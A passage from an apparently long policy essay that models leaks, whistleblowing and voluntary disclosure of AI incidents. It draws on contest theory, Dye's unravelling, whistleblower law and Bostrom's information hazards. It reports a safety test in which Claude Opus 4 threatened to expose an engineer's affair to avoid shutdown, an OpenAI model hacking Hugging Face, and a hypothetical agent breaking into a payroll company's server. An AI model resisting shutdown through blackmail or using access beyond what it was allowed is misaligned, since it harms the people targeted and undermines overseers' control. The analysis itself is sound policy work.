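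Suppose that reprisals such as dismissals, lawsuits and lost shares triple the leakers' cost of effort, so that k is 3. Disclosure in the contest is then 4/(4 + 18), or about 0.18. The table compares this case with two others, keeping the original benefit of 40 and giving the value of disclosure in brackets.

| | No third-party harm (T = 0) | Third-party harm from disclosure (T = 60) |
|---|---|---|
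| Best level | 0.40 (8) | 0.25 (5) |
| Contest without reprisals (k = 1) | 0.40 (8) | 0.40 (3.2) |
| Contest with reprisals (k = 3) | 0.18 (5.6) | 0.18 (4.6) |
| Leakers who care about third parties (G = 2, k = 1) | 0.25 (6.9) | 0.25 (5) |

If disclosure harms no third parties, reprisals reduce its value from 8 to 5.6. If third-party harm, T, is 60, the same reprisals raise its value from 3.2 to 4.6. With these numbers, reprisals help once T exceeds 37.5. They help only because they happen to suppress disclosure when leakers are ignoring some of the harm it does, not because they make anyone more careful.

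This is another case of the problem of second best, since removing the reprisals would make the outcome worse when T is 60. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, restates the lesson that a policy change can help or hurt depending on its context. He was replying to Ng, who argued that when the full optimum and the second best are both out of reach, fixing whatever faults one can is still best under quite general conditions. Applied to leaks, Ng's position would favour protecting insiders without waiting for an estimate of T, while Lipsey's would require at least some idea of how large T is. The model supports Lipsey's position, since whether protection helps depends on whether T is above or below 37.5.

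This is a weak defence of reprisals, even when third-party harm is large. With T at 60, the best value of k is 2, which brings the contest down to exactly 0.25. When k is above 6, the outcome is worse than it would be without reprisals, because too little is disclosed. The developer has no reason to stop at 2, because its combined loss from disclosure and spending on secrecy falls from 3.8 without reprisals to 2.0 when k is 3 and 1.1 when k is 6. Unless reprisals are expensive to carry out or drive away staff, it will want them as harsh as possible, whether or not disclosure hurts anyone outside the company.

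Leakers' own concern for third parties is a better remedy. If it halves what disclosure is worth to them, G is 2 and the contest gives 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25. That equals the optimum when T is 60, though the exact match again depends on the numbers chosen. The two sides also waste less on the contest, since their efforts cost 1.5 in total, compared with about 1.9 if reprisals with k at 2 had produced the same share.

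Conscience has another advantage over reprisals that the formula doesn't show. Reprisals only discourage disclosure, but an insider who cares about the payroll company's staff would push harder for it when silence was hurting them, so concern for third parties could raise G as well as lower it. Insiders can misjudge the harm, though, and if they hold back to protect third parties who were never in danger, the value falls from 8 to 6.9.

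### The right average and the wrong parts

The model so far has only one kind of information about an incident. Now suppose there are two, the fact that the incident happened and the technical method. For the fact, d is the share of a developer's incidents that become known, and for the method it is the share of the technical detail that becomes known.

The original numbers, with no third-party harm, can be divided between the fact and the method. The fact accounts for 37.5 of the benefit and the method for 2.5, while harm grows at the same rate, 50, for each. The best level of disclosure is then 37.5/50, or 0.75, for the fact and 2.5/50, or 0.05, for the method. If the ratio of the two sides' stakes is the same for both parts, the contest discloses 0.4 of each.

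The best disclosure levels are 0.75 for the fact of an incident and 0.05 for the method. They average 0.4, so the contest gets the overall level exactly right, but it applies that level to both. As a result, almost half of the incidents that people should hear about stay secret, and eight times as much of the method gets out as should. Disclosing the fact is worth 11 and disclosing the method does net damage of 3, for a total of 8. Setting the two levels separately would be worth about 14.1. The earlier optimum, also worth 8, was the best result only if everything had to be released at the same rate.

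Statistics on how many leaks occur, or on what share of the leaked information the public needed, therefore can't establish that the contest works. If a newspaper printed the method behind half of all incidents and a developer hid the other half, the average could still look acceptable.

The contest would disclose the right amount of both the fact and the method only if the stakes were very different for each. Full disclosure of the fact would have to benefit the leakers three times as much as it harmed the developer. For the method, the developer's stake would have to be 19 times the leakers'. The stakes over the method may be close to this in practice, because most readers don't care which line of code failed and a newspaper gains little by printing it. The fact is more of a problem because it is usually what embarrasses the developer, so the developer may fight hardest over the part the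 public most needs.

When a reporter negotiates with the developer over what to leave out, as the Times did with officials over the diplomatic cables, one contest effectively becomes two. The single share describes cases where nobody selects what to publish, as when an insider posts a complete set of logs online.

### What the model leaves out

A developer can release next year what it withholds today, but nobody can take back a method that criminals have already copied. When people are unsure how much harm a detail would do, this is a reason to disclose less of it at first than B/(H + T). Irreversibility also means that disclosures accumulate. If the two sides fight every year over whatever is still secret, and 0.4 of the remainder comes out each time, the total disclosed reaches 0.64 after two years and 0.78 after three. Disclosure of the method therefore exceeds the optimum by more than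 it does in the model. The harm from a late warning can be just as irreversible for someone whose account is already empty, so the same reasoning supports telling the people affected early.

The model also leaves out time. Before the payroll company repairs its server, T might be 60 and the best level 0.25. After the repair, T might be close to zero and the best level 0.4. A contest that releases 0.4 on the first day therefore discloses too much, though the same release would be right a month later. With warnings, the error is to disclose too little at first, because their benefit is greatest on the first day and shrinks with every day of delay. Adding time to the model would lower the best early level of disclosure for the method and raise it for the fact of the incident.

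False reports also lower the optimum. If a quarter of what leaks is untrue and does no good, B falls from 40 to 30 and the best level from 0.4 to 0.3, before counting any damage the false reports do. The level the contest produces stays at 0.4 until readers learn to distrust leaks, which would make leaking benefit sources less and so lower that level. But if the company has publicly denied the incident, a true leak also corrects the denial, so B should be higher.

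In the model, third parties are harmed but take no part in the contest. Suppose instead that the payroll company learns of the incident and wants to keep it out of the press. It is then on the developer's side, and because the cost of effort is constant, only the one with more at stake makes any effort. If the payroll company would lose 12 from full disclosure, it makes the effort in the developer's place and the share falls to 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. If it would lose only 5, it leaves the effort to the developer and the share stays at 0.4. If the company wanted publication and valued it at 9, it would raise the share to 0.6. Unless they organise, third parties with small individual stakes have no influence on either side, even if thousands of them have a large combined stake.

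The payroll company might prefer a third outcome, in which the developer tells it everything and tells the public nothing. Díaz-García and colleagues solve the contest for three rivals who each want a different outcome. If the private warning is worth 6 to the payroll company, their formula gives the public about 0.14 of the information, gives the payroll company alone 0.43, and leaves 0.43 with the developer. Letting third parties speak could therefore reduce what the public hears while improving what the victims hear. This assumes that the victims know about the incident, which the payroll company in the original case did not.

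Whether the two sides fight also depends on how the model translates effort into results. In Tullock's formula, a side that makes no effort loses everything if the other makes any, so both always fight, and the restraint that McCraw and Gikow described could never occur. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. Both sides may then choose peace, or one may give up. In one of his examples, the side with a quarter of the other's stake gives up and still keeps about 7% of the prize. Similarly, an insider who faces ruin might stop trying to disclose, while a little information still escapes by accident.

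A mild version of his formula changes the result considerably. Suppose that a lead of one unit of effort moves the share from 0.5 to only about 0.62. With stakes of 4 and 6, neither side then gains by making any effort, and half of the information comes out. That outcome is worth 7.5 if T is zero and nothing if T is 60. The one half comes from treating the two sides' efforts symmetrically, so it isn't a prediction. But the example shows that both sides can hold back, and so avoid wasting effort on the contest, while third parties remain unprotected.

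The last omission is the cost of effort, which lowers the value of every contest. When k is 1, the two sides' combined cost is 2.4. Subtracting this leaves 5.6 of the 8 that disclosure is worth without third-party harm. With T at 60, it leaves only 0.8 of the 3.2, barely better than complete silence, which is worth zero. Reprisals lower the combined cost to about 1.5, because they discourage the leakers and so give the developer less to fight against. Counting effort therefore makes reprisals look better, and they start to help once T passes about 23 instead of 37.5.

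This cost grows with the stakes, even though the share disclosed stays the same. If G were 40 and C were 60, the share disclosed would still be 0.4, but the two sides would spend 24 on the contest, three times what the disclosure was worth. Some of the leakers' effort is useful in itself, since a reporter who spends weeks checking a source's account may prevent a false story. It is harder to find such value in the money the developer spends looking for the source.

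## The case that developers win and too little comes out

People who campaign for AI whistleblowers think reprisals deter insiders from disclosing so strongly that developers usually get the silence they want. They propose to strengthen insiders' position through law and company policy. That would be unnecessary if developers disclosed enough on their own, and a well-known argument in economics suggests that they would disclose nearly everything.

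### Why a developer might disclose without pressure

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know how good their products are. A suspicious audience treats silence as bad news, as in Milgrom's later model with Roberts. Suppose an AI incident does harm of 0, 5 or 10, each equally likely, and the developer wants outsiders to believe the harm was small.

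Suppose an incident's harm is equally likely to be 0, 5 or 10. If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 5. A developer whose incident did no harm would therefore disclose it. Outsiders would then take silence to mean 5 or 10, which averages 7.5, so a developer whose incident scored 5 would disclose too. Only developers with a 10 would stay silent, and they would gain nothing because everyone could infer the harm. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI incidents, the public would not need leaks or reporting laws.

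In 1985 Ronald Dye, who studied what managers tell investors, explained why unravelling can stop partway. Outsiders often can't tell whether a silent company has found anything to disclose. Suppose the developer misses half of its incidents. Out of six typical incidents, it misses three, which do an average of 5 units of harm each, and detects three, which do 0, 5 and 10 units. If it hides only the worst of these, outsiders hear nothing about four of the six incidents. Those four did 25 units of harm in total, an average of 6.25 each.

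Silence therefore implies an expected harm of 6.25. A developer that finds an incident with a harm of 5 does better by disclosing it. One that finds an incident with a harm of 10 does better by staying silent, because the public can't tell it from a developer that noticed nothing. The public learns of a third of the incidents, but the developer discloses none of the worst ones it finds.

Better monitoring helps somewhat, but the developer will still hide its worst incidents as long as outsiders think it might have missed something. If it detected 90% of its incidents, outsiders would be more suspicious of silence, but they would infer a harm of 8.75, which is still better for the developer than admitting to a 10.

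Developers do miss incidents. Ten members of the House of Representatives pointed out in a September 2026 letter that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, they concluded that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". Dye's argument supports their conclusion, since a developer that chooses what to report will tend to leave out the worst incidents.

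### The penalty for candour

The example assumes that outsiders treat a disclosed harm of 5 as a 5. In practice they may overreact, or punish the company that disclosed it while ignoring others that kept quiet about the same problem.

In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page safety report with its new model, Claude Opus 4. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the test that drew the most attention. Testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer behind the decision, also fictional, was having an affair. When they prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down. The testers had designed the scenario to force a choice between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone.

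Headlines reported that the model had "resorted to blackmail". Anthropic also faced a backlash over a second test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct, and some critics pointed out that such results made users distrust the company as well as the model. A developer that had run neither test would have had nothing to publish, and outsiders could not have known whether it had skipped the tests or its model had passed them.

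Suppose we add a penalty of this kind to the example, so that any disclosure counts an extra 2 against the developer, whatever the harm. Admitting to a 5 now counts as 7. If developers hide both the 5s and the 10s, outsiders infer a harm of 6 from silence, so a developer with a 5 stays quiet and the public hears only about near misses. If the penalty is above 6, the public hears nothing. At a detection rate of 90%, though, a penalty of 2 would not silence a developer with a 5, because outsiders would infer a harm above 7 from its silence. So the penalty does the most damage where outsiders expect developers to miss many incidents.

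Goldman worried that the reaction would make other companies less forthcoming. She mentioned that OpenAI had released one model without a system card, the usual safety document, and that Google had published a thin one weeks late. Both happened before the blackmail headlines, so the headlines can't have caused them. Candour can also benefit the developer. An Anthropic manager told her the company hoped that sharing its safety standards would put pressure on other labs. OpenAI has since disclosed incidents of its own, although Congress and the press were already asking questions by then. Developers do face a penalty for disclosing, but nobody has measured how much disclosure it prevents.

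### Why insiders are a weak counterweight

An insider can change a developer's decision without leaking anything. Suppose a developer hides an incident with a harm of 10, and there is an even chance that an insider will expose it. If the incident is exposed, outsiders add 6 for the concealment and put the harm at 16. If it isn't, they assume the developer noticed nothing and put the harm at 5. The average is 10.5, so the developer does better to admit the harm of 10.

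If the chance of exposure is only one in four, the developer stays silent. Outsiders then rate silence at 6, because some silent developers are hiding something. A developer that hides an incident loses 8.5 on average. This is probably the best argument for strengthening insiders, since a credible threat of exposure would lead developers to disclose incidents themselves, with the logs and at a time they could plan. But the threat has to be large, and insiders have several reasons not to carry it out.

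Employees who speak out bear the consequences personally. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, of which 44–57% (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) is shares or similar equity. Many AI employees in the United States also depend on their employer for a visa, so a dismissed engineer may have to leave the country before a court hears her claim.

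The benefit goes to other people. In the payroll case, four thousand strangers would learn that somebody had seen their bank details, and the engineer would get at most a clear conscience. It doesn't necessarily help if several colleagues know, because each can hope that another will speak. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that every engineer who knows values the truth coming out at twice what speaking would cost her. One engineer alone would speak. If n engineers know and can't agree on who should do it, the chance that nobody speaks is

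(1/2)^(n/(n − 1))

The chance that nobody speaks up is 25% with two engineers and about 46% with ten. In Corchón's contest, a larger group made more effort in total, but there all effort added something, whereas here only one engineer needs to speak up.

Agreements with employers also discourage disclosure. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the promise would have covered criticism based entirely on public facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI apologised and promised to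 drop the terms.

The contest arguably worked here, since an insider resisted, reporters published and the company gave way. But it depended on someone who was prepared to lose $2 million, and it exposed a contract, which is much easier to verify than an account of a safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that companies can still ask for broad confidentiality agreements. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against whistleblowers, but an employee can't know beforehand what a court will do, so even an unenforceable agreement can keep her quiet.

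Thirteen current and former employees, including Kokotajlo, responded in June 2024 with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that developers had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments and none to share it with civil society. Until that changed, they argued, insiders were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Signing together only partly solved the volunteer's dilemma. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously.

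The signatories asked the companies for four commitments. The companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would not take away vested pay in retaliation for it. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. Finally, they would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. In return, the signatories accepted that employees should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed.

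### What the law protects

The most important existing protection for staff at the large AI developers is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It forbids employers to retaliate against a worker who reports a breach of any law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company. But many of the dangers that worry AI employees don't involve breaking a law. The institute gives the example of a company that releases a model after its own tests showed that a user could get it to help make biological weapons with a little effort. An employee who warned the government might have no protection under this section.

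In 2025, a group of experts appointed by California's governor addressed this problem in a draft report. In their comments on it, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) welcomed its support for people who disclose dangers that break no law, but objected to a passage that seemed to limit protection to cases where the company had violated its own policies. Under such a rule, a company could reduce its exposure by writing weaker policies. Bullock and Arnold recommended protecting anyone who reasonably believes there is a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a test that already applies to federal employees.

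California passed its own law, SB 53, that September. It gives staff at frontier AI companies some protection for reporting dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues write that it protects safety disclosures only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that exposes four thousand people's bank details is far below that threshold. The law also lists the ways in which the harm must come about. The Institute for Law & AI noted that a similar list in an earlier draft left out a model that gives expert help with ordinary explosives.

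The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would use the broader "substantial and specific" test. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, but it would not pay rewards. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial summary, someone who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay. Ganz and Koch want such laws to mention equity explicitly because existing statutes don't, although case law suggests employees could probably recover it.

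The bill has support from both parties and from 22 organisations that wrote to the responsible Senate committee, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office. It hasn't become law. In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but the following month senators voted against opening debate on that bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. His bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress convenes in January, so its supporters may have to start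 again.

A general European Union directive from 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law. Late in 2025 the EU also launched a secure tool for reports about AI companies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Under the directive, the authority has to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch consider these deadlines important because the main deterrent to potential whistleblowers is the belief that nobody will act.

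| | What an insider may report | Would it cover the payroll break-in? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Breaches of any law or regulation | Only if she reasonably believes it broke a law | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from AI | Almost certainly not | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses, breaches of federal law | Arguably | Pending |
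| EU directive | Breaches of EU law | Probably, if it breached data protection law | In force |

The engineer in the payroll case would have to work all this out before deciding whether to speak. Legal protection doesn't guarantee good treatment either. In July 2026 Chuck Grassley asked Meta about an allegation that it had dismissed two people who had lawfully cooperated with the Senate (Grassley's office, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*, 2026).

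### What companies offer their own staff

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the row over its agreements. Transformer found the policy general, with few specific guarantees. Reports go through the same legal team that would have to defend OpenAI if the matter went to court. Late in 2025 Anthropic was preparing to publish a policy, which would make it the second big AI developer to do so. Another company, which Koch declined to name, sent his AI Whistleblower Initiative a legal demand to stop a campaign that asked developers to publish their policies.

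Good internal channels would serve developers as well as whistleblowers. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that nearly all of them tried an official channel without success before approaching the press. A company that dealt with their concerns would learn about problems earlier and face fewer leaks. But concerns settled internally may never reach anyone outside the company, so better channels could improve safety while reducing what the public hears.

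Koch also wants companies to publish how many reports their internal channels receive and what happened to them. This would help with Dye's problem, which is that a developer can hide a 10 because outsiders don't know whether it found anything. If the developer had to publish a count of the serious concerns its staff had raised, outsiders could compare the count with the incidents it had announced and ask about the difference. Companies could respond by discouraging reports or classifying fewer of them as serious. OpenAI had not committed to publishing such figures when Transformer examined its policy.

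### The developers' reply about trade secrets

Developers reply that broad protection would let employees release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The Institute for Law & AI, which supports new protections, takes this concern seriously. If a law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a rival's algorithms, or the model itself, by hiring one employee with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. A public disclosure about a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile states reproduce it and harm the public.

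This is a good argument against protecting everything an insider might publish, but a much weaker one against the laws campaigners propose. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that if developers are worried about secrets, the law could protect only reports to a designated government office or hotline. Bullock and Arnold also recommend a secure office of this kind, partly because governments otherwise have no clear procedure for acting on what they hear. Security would matter a good deal, because an office holding reports about every developer would be an attractive target for spies.

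Ganz and Koch don't recommend legal protection for disclosures to the public. They write that international best practice supports such protection in cases of grave danger or long-ignored wrongdoing, but that it would be unprecedented in the United States. So campaigners are asking for less from the law than Hilton and colleagues asked of the companies in 2024. Their proposals would make it safer for insiders to tell a regulator, but talking to a newspaper would remain about as risky as it is now. That avoids most of the harm that worries developers, but the public would hear more only if the regulator chose to publish or if developers disclosed more for fear of being reported.

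The payroll company would benefit even less directly. California's older law protects reports to the government or inside the company, and the federal bill would protect reports to Congress, the Justice Department or the engineer's own managers. Neither would clearly protect her if she phoned the payroll company to say that a stranger's agent had opened its files, even though the call would reveal no trade secret and would reach the people best placed to warn the four thousand.

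## The case that leaks reveal too much or the wrong things

Developers have reasons for confidentiality beyond protecting trade secrets. The engineer who finds the payroll break-in sees only part of the incident. Her employer can find out whether the weakness is still open and who else runs the same software, and can then tell each audience what it needs to know. A leak is also harder to reverse than silence. Finally, developers need staff who will talk frankly to each other about what went wrong. OpenAI relied on this last reason when it defended dismissing three safety researchers in October 2026, saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

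A reasonable person could hold this position without thinking that insiders are malicious or that developers never hide anything.

### True information that does harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Several of the types he distinguishes apply to AI incidents. False alarms are a separate problem because the information is false.

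The exact weakness in the payroll company's server is a data hazard, because a criminal could use it directly. The news that an AI agent broke into a company by itself is an idea hazard. Even without technical details, it might prompt a capable criminal to try the same thing, since it helps to know that something can be done. An attention hazard can arise even from facts already public. Criminals have a huge number of possible targets, and a week of headlines about payroll companies would narrow their search.

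The argument therefore counts much less strongly against disclosing the event than against disclosing the method. Criminals learn little from one more report of an agent entering a server, since the Hugging Face attack already made headlines in 2026. Disclosing the method is dangerous until someone repairs the software. The people whose bank details the agent saw need to know about the event, but they don't need to know the method.

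Bostrom lists harms without weighing them against the benefits of information. He thinks the best response to a hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, and he notes that secrecy policies have often served special interests. Sometimes the danger comes from partial information, and the remedy is to release more. If a newspaper reported the payroll break-in but not the repair, clients might leave a company that was now safe. Trying to suppress information can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, a memoir Bostrom considers rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

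His categories also include embarrassment and the loss of secrets to competitors, so a developer could accurately call almost any unwelcome story an information hazard. Because the developer's own losses should count for less than harm to strangers, that label alone does little to show whether a story should be published.

### One mistaken insider is enough

Suppose that publishing a document would do more harm than good, and that 100 insiders have access to it. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If p is that chance and N is the number of insiders, the chance that at least one publishes is

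1 − (1 − p)^N

This comes to 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The insider who is most optimistic about leaking decides for everybody, even if the group's average judgement is sound.

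The 87% depends on the insiders judging independently and acting on their judgement. The following table relaxes those assumptions, using invented numbers.

| Assumption | Chance of a mistaken publication |
|---|---|
| 100 insiders judge independently | 87% |
| Ten teams of ten, whose members always agree with each other | 18% |
| Each would-be leaker consults a colleague, who goes along half the time | 63% |
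| The colleague judges independently, with the same 2% chance of error | 4% |
| Fear of reprisal stops nine in ten would-be leakers | 18% |

Colleagues who read the same memos and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure is probably well below 87%. If all 100 always agreed, the figure would be 2%. Consulting a colleague helps most when the colleague thinks independently, and less when the would-be leaker picks a friend who already shares her view. Asking anyone may also expose the leaker.

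Fear of reprisal stops justified leaks as well as mistaken ones. Suppose that publication would do good in another case, and each insider has a 10% chance of recognising this and leaking. With 100 insiders, publication is almost certain, and reprisals that stop nine in ten would-be leakers lower the chance to 63%. That reduction might be acceptable, since the same reprisals cut the chance of a mistaken publication from 87% to 18%. But if only five people know, reprisals cut the chance of a mistaken publication from 10% to 1%, and the chance of a justified one from 41% to 5%. The curse is therefore a better argument for guarding documents that hundreds of employees can open than for silencing the few who know about a particular incident.

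Bostrom and colleagues prefer that people correct for the curse themselves. An insider who finds that she alone wants to publish should treat her colleagues' reluctance as evidence that she is wrong. In one version of their model, the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person is able to act, she should do so whenever her estimate of the benefit is above zero. If two people are able to act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1.

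At an AI company this correction can go too far. The engineer's colleagues may be silent because they think publication would do harm, or because they fear losing their visas and unvested shares. Silence out of fear is not evidence of whether publication would help, so the more harshly a developer treats leakers, the less its insiders can learn from each other's silence.

Another remedy is for the insider to imagine a vote and publish only if she thinks a majority would agree. The result depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues concede that most of the officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against Ellsberg. A wider electorate might have supported him, and they suggest that there may be moral grounds for including everyone the decision affects. In the payroll case, that would include the payroll company and the four thousand people, who would probably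 vote to hear about the break-in and to keep the method secret. The developer's engineers, many of whom own its shares, might well vote against disclosing the break-in.

The paper also says that it is "not at all clear" that following its advice would have improved history, a point taken up in a critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues reply that mavericks' successes may be easier to remember than their failures. They add that where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the amount of unilateral action closer to the best level. This is another form of Bickel's idea that two errors can partly cancel out. Unvested shares and confidentiality agreements discourage AI insiders from leaking, so the curse alone is not enough to show that they leak too much.

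The same arithmetic applies to a company's approval process, where any one approver can block an announcement. If five departments must approve a disclosure that would do good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the company will block it 41% of the time.

The unilateralist's curse does damage only when publication is harmful on balance. Publishing the technical method is often harmful in this way, at least before the flaw is repaired. But disclosing the event itself usually does more good than harm, so having many insiders who could reveal it makes a good outcome more likely.

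### What rivals learn

Competitors can also learn from a leak how far ahead a developer is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, but the winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. Enmity measures how much each team minds losing, and at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

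With two teams, enmity at 1 and µ at 2, the model gives no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if both capabilities are public. Public knowledge raises the risk because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Even in this model, more information can reduce the risk. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, the risk is about 67% when capabilities are public, compared with 78% when each team knows only its own. The model also makes the race as decisive as possible, because the slightest lead wins outright. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a dangerous military technology and lets the outcome depend less strictly on who is ahead. In that second model, more decisive races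 are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities can raise the risk, but it can also lower it, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

A bigger problem for the argument against incident leaks is that the information in these models is about capabilities, not accidents. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model already know exactly how much danger each cut in safety brings, so they would learn nothing from an incident report. Real developers are much less sure of the danger. A rival that heard about the payroll break-in might conclude that the developer's agents were very good at hacking and speed up its own work. It might also check whether its own test environment could fail in the same way. The model doesn't show which reaction would be stronger.

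The racing argument therefore counts mainly against leaking how a model works or how well it performs. The suspected leak that led to the OpenAI dismissals, for example, concerned a new model's internal design, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. An account of an incident can usually leave out the design, though it will still reveal something of what the agent can do. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building the trust rivals need to reach agreements.

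### Staff who write less down

Suppose the payroll engineer wants to write in the team's chat that somebody should have noticed the break-in on the first day. If she expects her message to leak to a newspaper, she may phone a colleague instead or say nothing, which leaves a gap in the record for whoever investigates the incident later. Her manager might also tell three people about the break-in instead of thirty, so the team running the next test never hears about it.

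The best evidence for this effect comes from central banking. Bostrom cites a study by Meade and Stasavage (2008) of the committee that sets American interest rates. After it began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members seemed to voice less dissent, and the quality of debate appeared to fall. Fear of leaks can also stop information from reaching people who need it. The US Army and the FBI did not tell President Truman about decoded messages that documented Soviet spying, because they thought his White House was too leaky. *Live and Let Leak* (Shafer 2014) takes this example from a book by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who used it to show that excessive secrecy can harm security.

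Neither case is quite like that of an AI developer. The committee's members knew that every word would come out, whereas an engineer faces only a small chance that any particular message will leak. She may also worry more about her manager than about the press. Hunting for leakers can silence staff too. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that one of the dismissed researchers feared staff would now be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". Nobody has measured whether the fear of leaks or the fear of leak hunts silences more people.

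This argument is strongest against releasing raw internal messages, drafts and the names of the people who wrote them. A short public statement that an agent entered a payroll company's server, and that monitoring missed it for two days, does not expose anyone's half-formed thoughts. Publishing the event still carries some risk to candour, because if every logged incident makes the news, some staff will find reasons not to log one. It is safer to publish findings without linking them to individual employees.

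### Who checks the leaker?

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the book that Shafer reviews, Rahul Sagar argues that unauthorised disclosure should remain illegal because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. Anonymous leakers are even harder to trust, because outsiders can't judge what they knew or hoped to gain.

Sagar would excuse a leaker who breaks the law if she meets five conditions. She must reveal real wrongdoing or abuse of authority, rely on evidence rather than hearsay, avoid a disproportionate threat to public safety, and disclose as little as possible. She must also identify herself and accept the consequences, to show good faith.

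A leaker's motive matters even when the documents are genuine, because the leaker chooses which true facts to release. McCraw and Gikow give the example of Valerie Plame, an undercover CIA officer. During the George W. Bush administration, journalists were given her name, apparently to discredit her husband, a diplomat who had questioned the case for war in Iraq. The information was accurate, and a columnist published it. In an AI company, an engineer with a grudge could release logs that make a colleague look careless but withhold the warning that the colleague sent.

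Shafer, an American journalist, replies that Sagar overestimates the damage leaks do. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, predicting irreparable harm. Another publication printed similar information, and Shafer says the harm never came. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's side in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. Internal government reviews found that the 2010 leak of diplomatic cables had done only limited damage abroad. Shafer accepts that leaks of battle plans or codes could get people killed, but thinks spies are more interested in such secrets than the press is.

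Shafer's examples show that officials exaggerate, but they are weaker evidence that leaks do little harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the same hydrogen bomb article and think it is perhaps too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake. A state that learned something useful from the article would be unlikely to announce it. Shafer also gives little attention to cases like Plame's, in which a leak harms an individual without endangering the nation. Leaks about AI incidents could easily harm a payroll company, or someone whose file the agent opened, in the same way.

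Sagar's conditions would exclude many useful disclosures about AI. A near miss may involve no wrongdoing, and the engineer could lose several hundred thousand dollars in shares if she identified herself. But his objection is a weak reason not to disclose the event if someone independent can check the logs, because that person can establish whether an agent entered the server, whatever the engineer's motives. Her motives matter more when she explains why it happened, because leaving out a single email can change who seems to be at fault.

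### What reporters gain and what editors leave out

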